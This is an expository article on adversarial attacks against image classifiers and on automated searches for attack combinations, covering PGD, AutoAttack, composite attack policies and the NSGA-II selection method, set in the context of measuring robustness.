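# Automated search for adversarial attacks with AutoML and evolutionary algorithms, and its limits beyond L-infinity perturbations

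## Adversarial examples, threat models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and co-workers with first noticing such examples in image classification, where an alteration that people often cannot see is enough to change a network's answer.

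Researchers use attacks mostly to measure robustness. They attack a model on a set of test inputs, and the share it still gets right is its robust accuracy. A weak attack makes a vulnerable model look robust, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the attack and how carefully they tuned it. Since about 2020, researchers have done part of this work with automated machine learning (AutoML), which chooses and tunes algorithms by search, and with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidates and keep the best.

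### Classifiers, logits and loss

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. CIFAR-10, the dataset of small images used in most of the experiments below, has ten classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten logits. For K classes, the logits are written z_1 to z_K, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by giving class i the probability e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j.

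A loss function reduces the output to a single number, which is large when the classifier does badly on the correct class y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both use the gradient, which for an attack contains one slope per input value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

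Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

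### Threat models and norm balls

Testing a claim of robustness requires knowing what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as part of the defence.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, only one direction of error may matter, since an attacker gains by passing off a malicious program as harmless but usually not by the reverse. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend the white-box assumption because, as in cryptography, designers cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret.

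Capabilities are the hard part. What one would like to say is that the attacker may make any change that leaves the correct answer alone, but no formula captures that. Most work substitutes a distance. The p-norm of a change v with n entries is

```
||v||_p = (|v_1|^p + ... + |v_n|^p)^(1/p)
```

and the norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original is at most a budget ε. Four norms turn up in this literature. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all, and the table gives the size under each norm of one and the same change: every value moves by 8/255 of the pixel range.

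| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values changed | 3,072 (or 1,024 whole pixels) |
| L1 | the sum of all the changes | about 96.4 |
| L2 | straight-line (Euclidean) length | about 1.74 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 8/255, about 0.031 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that limits changes to CIFAR-10 images to 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit, but the change has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. Conversely, an attacker can stay within the L2 limit while changing a single value by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity limit permits. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and a model trained to resist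 changes in one may do poorly in the other.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues defend the norm ball as precise enough to test against. They argue that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although robustness inside the ball does not guarantee robustness outside it. Unrestricted attacks drop the norm and require only that the correct answer stay clear to people.

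### FGSM, PGD and their loss functions

The simplest attack on the L-infinity ball takes one step. Goodfellow and his co-authors named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

```
x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)
```

Each input value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that value. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation inside the ball would raise it more. Real losses curve, so the slope at the starting point may be wrong a short distance away.

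Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and looking again after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular, the attack can start from a random point in the ball and then repeats

```
x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign(gradient of L at x_t) )
```

where α is the step size and Proj moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity the projection is just clipping. Take a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The value may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and its slope is positive. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the slope has turned negative by then, because the other 3,071 values have moved as well, the third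 step brings it down to 106. FGSM would have gone straight to 108 or 92 and stayed there. For the L2 ball the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well on their own CIFAR-10 model, where Croce and Hein (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020) later lowered the robust accuracy from the published 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD did much worse on many other models, which Croce and Hein attributed to its fixed step size and the loss.

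Three losses matter here. With y the correct class:

```
cross-entropy = -z_y + log( e^z_1 + ... + e^z_K )
margin        = -z_y + (highest logit among the other classes)
DLR           = margin / (highest logit - third-highest logit)
```

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The margin loss, which Croce and Hein take from Carlini and Wagner and call the CW loss, is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Croce and Hein also propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides this difference by the spread of the top scores.

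The division makes the DLR loss independent of the scale of the logits. If the logits are 3, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, cross-entropy is about 0.35, the margin loss is −1 and the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's answer on any picture, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But cross-entropy drops to around 10^−44, and its gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. The margin loss becomes −100, while the DLR loss stays at −1/3.

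Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this property. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy, so the attack had apparently almost no effect. The same algorithm with a targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made plain PGD with cross-entropy give a far more accurate estimate of robustness. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under the improved PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from the best ordinary PGD to the improved version lowered the average by less than two points for any given loss. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice of optimiser, which is one reason why automated searches select the loss.

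### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly for norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes. Finding one that fools the model proves that the input is not robust, but finding none does not prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed one. The measured accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower, provided that the attack makes only permitted changes. When two valid attacks are run on the same model and inputs, the one that yields the lower accuracy gives the better measurement.

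Certification methods prove that no permitted change fools the model on a given input, and so give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one model of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein could report both a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from attacks. Bounds this close are unusual, because certified bounds tend to fall far short of the real robustness unless the designers trained the model with certification in mind. Most published robustness figures come with no certified lower bound.

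Even modest cuts to the attack can raise measured robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 paper on the trade-off between discriminability and robustness, used a reduced version of the standard test, with 40 steps instead of 100, one component left out and a quarter of the test images. Its figures were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Some of that difference may come from the choice of images, but it is close to the 0.7-point gap between the top two CIFAR-10 entries in the original RobustBench paper.

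### Gradient masking and attacks written by hand

The logit-scaling example is an accidental case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. All the adversarial examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted defences that obfuscate gradients into three kinds. Some contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the input. Others add randomness, so a single gradient reflects only one random sample. The third kind runs a long loop of computations that makes gradients vanish or explode. The paper also lists signs that an attack is not working properly, such as when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients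 did not. An attack with an unlimited budget should also reduce accuracy to zero, since the attacker can replace the entire image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, an iterative attack failed this test, leaving one network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255.

Attackers can get around each kind of obfuscated gradient. If a step in the defence has no derivative, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient on the backward pass (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws (Expectation over Transformation, EOT). If the defence contains a loop, a change of variables can avoid differentiating through it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference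 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Each remedy requires someone to work out first what in the defence is hiding the gradient, so the field came to expect adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the weakness lay, wrote a loss that gradient descent could handle, ran the attack, and revised the guess. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer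 and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in the input makes the network's predictions jump and the gradient becomes meaningless. Because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Defences still fail in this way. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that combines its internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. They attributed its apparent robustness to severe gradient masking, and used standard adaptive techniques to cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of their report had claimed a larger drop, because a bug let the changes grow to ten times the budget. A reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks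 Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), puts the figure at up to twenty times. An attack that exceeds the budget gives no upper bound on robust accuracy within it, so anyone running an attack, manual or automated, has to check its output against the budget. The reply also claims that successful changes within the proper budget often misled human observers too. If so, some of the changed images are not adversarial examples, and staying within the 8/255 ball is a less reliable sign that the correct answer has not changed than most evaluations assume.

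### AutoAttack and what it can miss

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, so that test results would not depend on anyone's tuning. Each attack works from the original image rather than the previous attack's output, and later attacks run only on images that earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, the improved PGD mentioned above. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a targeted DLR loss for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), also uses nine target classes,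 but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction instead of the largest loss within the ball. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with a budget of 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, which makes it the safeguard against gradient masking.

AutoAttack combines different attacks, which helps because one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% robust accuracy, while the targeted DLR version left 0.00%. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Across 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had published for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The paper proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not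 claim it was the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack remains the standard evaluation in 2026. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard and describes AutoAttack as widely accepted, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says RobustBench currently uses it. However, *Adversarial Frontiers* also argues that a single fixed budget is a brittle basis for comparing models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) preferred a milder test because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without special robustness training to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to distinguish.

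A more basic limitation is that the standard test uses a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients, randomness or an internal optimisation loop, which are close relatives of the three designs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described. This rule makes the leaderboard more reliable, but it also means that the test has been shown to work chiefly on models that suit gradient attacks. The test can also overestimate the robustness of models that the rule allows. The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. They have since added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient-based attacks. It indicates that a tailored attack may be necessary, which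 the user would have to write.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) start from this gap. Researchers choose an ensemble's attacks and settings before they have seen the defence, so the ensemble covers only a small part of the possible attacks. Earlier hand-made adaptive attacks mostly reuse the same techniques: changing a known algorithm's settings, using a different loss, and removing or replacing a troublesome layer. A program can try combinations of these techniques. Yao and colleagues claim to automate only some of the work and leave the invention of truly new attacks to people, so they disagree with Tramèr and colleagues less than it first appears.

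Anyone who builds such a program must choose a search space, an objective and a search algorithm. The search space is the set of attacks the program may consider, so it can never find an attack outside that set. The objective is the score used to rank candidates, most obviously the number of test images on which each one fools the model. The search algorithm decides which candidate to try next. It should need few tries, because scoring a single candidate means running a complete attack on a batch of images.

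## Defining what the search may choose

Automated attack searches differ most in what they allow the program to vary. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) let it choose existing attacks, order them and set two parameters for each. Later work added loss functions, changes to the network, and the connections between attacks. Each addition makes the search space larger and the search slower, so it is worth including only if it makes new attacks available.

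### A sequence of existing attacks

Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA) treats an attack policy as a sequence of N base attacks, each of which starts from the image that the previous one produced. This is a series composition. If A_1 to A_N are the chosen attacks, the policy computes

```
x_1 = A_1(x;       ε_1, t_1)
x_2 = A_2(x_1;     ε_2, t_2)
...
x_N = A_N(x_(N-1); ε_N, t_N)
```

Here ε_i is the magnitude, the most that attack i may change the image it receives, and t_i is its number of steps. CAA does not search over step sizes. Mao and colleagues changed the base attacks so that each adjusts its step size as it runs, as Auto-PGD does.

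The pool for the L-infinity ball has six attacks, including FGSM and PGD. The momentum iterative attack (MI) averages the gradient over successive steps. CW is PGD with the margin loss. The multi-targeted attack (MT) runs PGD towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. SPSA estimates slopes from pairs of queries, so it needs no gradients. The seventh option, the identity, leaves the image unchanged, so the policies of length three include all the shorter ones.

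CAA allows eight evenly spaced values each for the magnitude and the step count. With a budget of 8/255 and a maximum of 200 steps, the choices are 1/255, 2/255, ..., 8/255 for the magnitude and 25, 50, ..., 200 for the step count. Each position in the sequence then has 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 settings, and a sequence of three has 448³, or about 90 million.

Mao and colleagues' formula gives far more than the "thousands of possible policies" they mention. Even sequences of two attacks number about 200,000. The formula counts some policies more than once, because FGSM always takes a single step and the identity has no settings, so the 448 settings amount to only 329 different operations. Removing these duplicates, and counting policies that differ only in the identity's position as one, leaves about 35 million. "Thousands" is right for CAA's separate search for unrestricted attacks, which varies only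 the choice and order of attacks. That pool holds 19 attacks, most of them image corruptions such as fog and blur, plus the identity, which gives 20³ = 8,000 sequences of length three.

The best L-infinity policy that CAA found runs MT for 50 steps, then MT for 25, then CW for 125. The target was a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, which means training on images an attack has already altered. All three attacks use the full 8/255, and nearly all the other white-box policies in the paper start at or close to the full budget. Offering eight magnitudes instead of one multiplies the number of three-attack policies by up to 512, and most of the extra policies seem to be of little use. Mao and colleagues did find policies with small magnitudes when they searched for images that would fool a second model whose gradients the attack could not use. All six policies from that experiment start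 with FGSM at 2/255 or 3/255.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the choice of pool is critical. They found that MI and PGD add little to each other because they work in nearly the same way. They also suggest that CW was useful because its margin loss complements attacks that use cross-entropy. That can't be the whole explanation, since their appendix defines MT with a margin loss too. The search could not settle the question because each attack in CAA has its loss built in, so the program can't change the loss while keeping the attack.

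### Re-projection

Each base attack in a CAA sequence limits its change relative to the image it receives, which earlier attacks may already have altered. Three attacks with a magnitude of 8/255 each could move one pixel value by 24/255 in total. CAA therefore inserts a re-projection step between consecutive attacks, which cuts back the accumulated change if it exceeds the budget for the whole policy.

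This works like the projection in PGD. If the first attack raises a pixel value by 6/255 and the second by another 5/255, re-projection clips the total from 11/255 to 8/255. With an L2 budget of 0.5, it scales a total change of length 0.7 down to 0.5. The last attack's output needs the same check, because it can also exceed the budget.

Without re-projection, policies that leave the perturbation ball would score best because they fool the model on more images, and the search would return one of them. Re-projection prevents this wherever the threat model is defined by a distance limit. CAA's unrestricted policies have no distance limit on the image as a whole, so re-projection cannot constrain them.

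### A grammar for adaptive attacks

CAA can combine and tune attacks, but it cannot change the network through which they compute gradients. Adaptive AutoAttack, the search tool of Yao and colleagues, can do this as well. Its space has three parts: attacks, losses and network transformations. A grammar, meaning a set of rules for building larger expressions out of smaller ones, defines the attacks:

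```
S = S ; S               run both separately, return the first success
  | randomize S         use a random starting point or random seed
  | repeat S, n         run S n times
  | EOT S, n            average the gradient over n random draws
  | try S for n         stop S after n seconds
  | base attack with settings and a loss
```

Because S appears in its own definition, the rules nest. For example, the grammar can express five randomised runs of PGD followed by Square Attack.

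The eight base attacks include FGSM, PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. A fifth, NES, estimates gradients from queries. The other three, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, are the algorithms behind AutoAttack. The search space therefore contains AutoAttack's components, but the program must find suitable settings and an order for them itself.

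Each base attack has its own parameter ranges. PGD may take 20 to 200 steps, with a relative step size between 0.001 and 1. Auto-PGD may take 20 to 500 steps, and the search can also change the share of successful steps below which Auto-PGD halves its step size. Square Attack may make 1,000 to 8,000 queries, whereas AutoAttack fixes the number at 5,000. Some of these settings are continuous, so this search space is infinite, while CAA's has 90 million possibilities.

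Tuning alone helps considerably. When Yao and colleagues restricted the search space to FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack and tuned only their settings, the attacks they found were on average 5.5% stronger than the best of the four with library defaults. The tuned versions of PGD typically took larger steps and more of them.

Yao and colleagues list five loss formulas. The previous section described three of them, cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. The L1 loss is minus the score of the correct class, and logit matching moves the logits of the altered image towards those of a real image from another class. Each formula can be untargeted, targeted, or the difference between the two versions. All except cross-entropy can use either the logits or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. That makes 3 + 4 × 3 × 2 = 27 kinds of loss, not counting the choice of how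 many target classes to try. Some combinations make little sense, such as DLR on probabilities, since DLR was designed for logits. Yao and colleagues leave them in and expect the search to discard them. Restricting the choice to untargeted cross-entropy and L1 on the logits lowered the search score by 3% on average.

The network transformations produce a substitute model that is easier to attack. The program treats the network as a graph of operations and may remove any operation whose input and output have the same dimensions. It may also apply BPDA, which replaces an operation on the backward pass with a differentiable approximation, either the identity, a 1×1 convolution layer or a two-layer convolutional network. The program trains the two convolutional approximations to imitate the operation they replace.

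The substitute only generates candidate images. The program then runs every candidate through the original model, including its defence, and counts a success only if that model misclassifies it. Without this rule, the search could delete the layers that do the classifying and appear to succeed on every image.

The different parts of the space are useful against different defences:

| What the defence does | What the search can use |
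|---|---|
| Applies a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression | A differentiable stand-in on the backward pass |
| Adds a layer that distorts the gradient | Removal of that layer |
| Changes the input at random | Averaging over random draws, repeated runs |
| Makes gradients uninformative throughout the network | Square Attack, NES, a different loss |
| Rejects suspicious inputs with a detector | A different loss, or a deliberately weaker attack |

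The best stand-in depends on the operation. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best, because compression returns nearly the same picture and the trained stand-ins overfitted their limited data. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so the identity imitates it poorly. Robust accuracy on one model with this encoding was 18.5% with the identity, 8.9% with the single layer and 3.7% with the two-layer network. The program found this by trying all three, though a person who knew the defence might have guessed it.

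Removing a layer helped against the reverse sigmoid, an extra function on the logits that obfuscates the gradient. Removal helps less when the layer actually makes the attack harder. On two models that rotate each input by a random angle, the search kept the rotation and made progress with a mix of losses and settings that need more compute.

The base attacks do not account for detectors. The search does so when it ranks them, by counting an attack as successful only if the detector accepts the altered image and the classifier mislabels it. Against one detector defence, the program chose PGD with the L1 loss, which Yao and colleagues describe as a relatively weak attack. The detector caught stronger attacks because they produced overconfident predictions, which this one did not. Yao and colleagues include superseded attacks in the search space partly for this reason.

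### Series, ensembles and everything between

The semicolon in Yao and colleagues' grammar combines attacks into an ensemble like AutoAttack, whereas CAA runs attacks in series, passing the image from each one to the next. Mao and colleagues argue that a series is stronger because an early attack can bring the image close to a decision boundary, making it easier for a later attack to succeed.

Their introductory example does not establish this. Running a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, and then FGSM in series achieved a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. But the series could change each image more, because it applied both attacks, while each of the ensemble's adversarial images came from only one.

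The comparison is fairer inside a norm ball, because re-projection holds the series and the ensemble to the same perturbation budget. In that setting, robust accuracy on seven CIFAR-10 models was 0.2 to 0.9 points lower under CAA's policy than under the best ensemble from the same pool. This still doesn't isolate the effect of connecting attacks in series, because the ensemble used MT, PGD and CW, while CAA's series used MT twice and then CW.

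The two designs are also similar in practice. In their experiments, Mao and colleagues keep the output of every stage and count an image as broken if any of these outputs fools the model. Keeping them all is sensible, because a later attack could undo an earlier success. CAA as tested is thus an ensemble that differs from an ordinary one only in that each attack after the first starts from earlier results. The first attack contributes exactly what it would in an ordinary ensemble.

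Starting an attack from the previous attack's output can hurt as well as help. Suppose the first attack raises a pixel value by 8/255, and the second has a magnitude of 8/255, measured from the image it receives, as CAA's definition specifies. The second attack can then put the value anywhere from 0 to 16/255 above the original, and re-projection cuts this range to between 0 and 8/255. If success requires a value below the original, the second attack cannot reach it, but an attack that starts from the original image can.

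In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) let the search choose each attack's starting image. Their memetic algorithm, which combines evolutionary search with local improvement of individual candidates, describes each base attack by five numbers. These select the attack, its loss, magnitude, step count and starting image. A starting value of 0 means the original image, and k means the output of attack k. For three attacks, the starting values [0,0,0] give the ensemble wiring of AutoAttack, and [0,1,2] give the series wiring of CAA. With [0,1,1], the second and third attacks both start from the output of the first.

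The first attack can start only from the original image, the second has two options, the third has three, and so on, so three attacks can be wired in 6 ways and four in 24. Sun and colleagues also let the search choose the loss separately from the attack, with seven losses available. By the same counting as before, each of their five L-infinity attacks has 7 × 8 × 8 settings, or 2,240 for the whole pool. A policy of four attacks can then take about 600 trillion forms. CAA's formula gives 40 billion for four attacks, so the choice of losses and wiring makes the space 15,000 times larger, even with a smaller pool. To keep the search manageable, Sun and colleagues start it with every magnitude at the maximum, because sequences in which no attack uses the full budget perform much worse.

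They then tested the wiring by itself. They took a fixed sequence of four attacks, changed only the starting points, and ran all 24 versions on a CIFAR-10 model with a regularisation defence. Some of the results were:

| Starting points | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| [0,0,0,0], ensemble | 3.6% | 711 s |
| [0,1,2,3], series | 3.6% | 372 s |
| [0,1,1,1] | 3.0% | 385 s |
| [0,0,2,0] | 3.0% | 513 s |
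| [0,1,2,0] | 5.0% | 444 s |

The pure series and the pure ensemble were equally strong, but the series took about half the time. The two best wirings and the worst were all mixtures. With 500 test images, the difference between 3.6% and 3.0% is three images, and the lowest of 24 results will tend to be low partly by chance. In a similar test with three attacks on a CIFAR-100 model, five of the six wirings gave 27.0% and the sixth gave 26.8%, a difference of one image. These results support searching over connections more for speed than for strength. They also give little support to the idea that a series is inherently stronger than an ensemble.

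### Taking the attacks apart

All the search spaces described so far treat algorithms such as PGD as whole units. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) breaks them into components and recombines them. It divides an attack into a surface, which turns the model's output into a direction for changing the input, and a traveler, which moves the input in that direction.

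The surface begins with the Jacobian, a table of slopes for how each input value affects each class score. A loss function, a saliency map and a norm then turn this table into a step. The saliency map re-weights the input values, for instance to favour those that lower the correct class's score while raising the others. The norm sets the shape of the step. L-infinity keeps only the sign of each slope, L2 scales the gradient to length one, and L0 keeps only the largest entry.

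The traveler contains an optimiser and two optional features, a random start and a change of variables. With the change of variables, each pixel value is (tanh(w) + 1)/2, and the attack adjusts w instead of the pixel directly. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping.

| Component | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, DLR, none | 4 |
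| Saliency map | from the JSMA attack, from DeepFool, none | 3 |
| Norm | L0, L2, L-infinity | 3 |
| Random start | on, off | 2 |
| Change of variables | on, off | 2 |
| Optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, Auto-PGD's, FAB's | 4 |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm, which matches the paper's total. Eight of these were already known, and the other 568 were new. PGD, for instance, combines cross-entropy, no saliency map, the L-infinity norm, a random start, no change of variables and plain gradient steps. Replacing its loss with DLR and its optimiser with Auto-PGD's gives a component of AutoAttack. Replacing only the optimiser, with Adam, gives a previously unnamed attack.

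Sheatsley and colleagues needed no search algorithm because a space of 576 attacks is small enough to test completely. They ran every attack on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware, and compared the components. Attacks performed worse with the change of variables in all 86 comparisons that reached statistical significance. A designer could reasonably leave it out of a larger space, which would halve the number of combinations.

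Most components were harder to judge because their value depended on the model. On CIFAR-10 models with adversarial training, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of comparisons, but on ordinary models the two were about even. For one L2 threat model on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained version. These results support running a new search for each kind of defence, and they are also evidence against trimming a search space based on one model.

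The count of 576 covers combinations of components but not their numerical settings, while CAA's 90 million policies are mostly different settings of a few algorithms. The two totals therefore measure different kinds of variety, and the larger one may represent less variety overall.

### Attacks outside the space

Each of these search spaces excludes some attacks, which no search within it can find. All 576 attacks of Sheatsley and colleagues begin with the Jacobian, so a defence that makes gradients useless can defeat them all. They mention BPDA and black-box components as possible extensions. Their study also leaves out targeted attacks, including MT, the strongest single attack in CAA's L-infinity pool. CAA does not include averaging over random draws or differentiable stand-ins. Its searches can beat AutoAttack on a given model, but they cannot reproduce it because CAA's L-infinity pool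 lacks both FAB and Square Attack.

Yao and colleagues call their search space "inherently incomplete", and they tested what happens when it lacks a needed component. Tramèr and colleagues had broken one detector defence by interpolating between the original image and an adversarial one, which the search space cannot express. The search selected the weak PGD attack instead, which left 3.07% robust accuracy compared with 0% for the handmade attack. Yao and colleagues also removed NES from the space and attacked a k-Winners-Take-All model known to be vulnerable to it. The search selected Square Attack, which left 2.31% compared with 0.16% for NES. In a third case, the search beat a handmade attack that used a backtracking technique missing from the space, although it needed a sequence of eight attacks. A missing component often has a good substitute, but the user cannot tell when it doesn't.

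Results on adversarially trained models are harder to interpret. On five leading models from RobustBench, Yao and colleagues' tool improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points, and every attack it found was a variation on Auto-PGD. They take this partly as a sign that the search space is too narrow, but AutoAttack may also have already been close to the models' true robust accuracy. Only a proof or an attack from outside the search space could distinguish between these explanations.

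Adding more parts is the obvious remedy, and it may require fewer extra trials than the size of the space suggests. Yao and colleagues made their search space four times larger by adding eight useless attacks and four useless losses, and the search needed one and a half times as many trials to find attacks as strong as before. But useless parts are probably easy to learn to avoid, and a part that helps only in one rare combination would take longer to find. Someone also has to think of each new part, unless the search writes attacks as programs, using operations smaller than any named attack.

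## Choosing the objective and the search algorithm

Even a long search tries only a tiny fraction of the attacks in its space. CAA has about 90 million L-infinity policies of length three, and Mao and colleagues tried about 420. The result therefore depends on which policies the search algorithm tries and which of them the objective ranks best.

### How NSGA-II works

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidates over successive generations. In attack search, each candidate is a policy, stored as a list of numbers that give the attack, magnitude and step count at each position. In every generation, the algorithm picks some candidates as parents, recombines and alters them to produce offspring, scores the offspring, and keeps the best of the old and new candidates. Because it uses only the scores, it can search over discrete choices, such as PGD or Square Attack, that have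 no gradient between them.

Attack search usually has two goals, to lower robust accuracy and to use little computation. A policy can be better on one and worse on the other, so picking the best policy is harder than it would be with a single score. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002, compares candidates by dominance. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one.

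Here are five invented policies, with cost measured in attack steps:

| Policy | Robust accuracy | Steps | Dominated by | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 900 | none | 1 | infinite |
| B | 50.5% | 500 | none | 1 | 0.875 |
| C | 51.0% | 400 | none | 1 | 1.375 |
| D | 54.0% | 100 | none | 1 | infinite |
| E | 52.0% | 600 | B, C | 2 | not needed |

The first operation is non-dominated sorting. No policy dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first front, or Pareto front. B and C are each stronger than E and take less computation, so E goes in the second front. In a larger population, the algorithm would set the first front aside and repeat the test on the remaining policies until it had assigned every policy to a front.

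Suppose only three policies can survive. The first front has four, so NSGA-II drops the one with the smallest crowding distance, which measures how far apart a policy's neighbours on the front are. The two ends of the front, A and D, get an infinite distance so that they survive. For B and C, the algorithm takes the gap between the policy's two neighbours on each goal, divides it by the front's whole range on that goal, and adds the results. B's neighbours, A and C, are 1 point apart out of 4 and 500 steps apart out of 800, giving 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875. C's neighbours, B and D, give 3.5/4 + 400/800 = 1.375. NSGA-II therefore drops B, although no policy dominates it, because A and C offer similar trade-offs.

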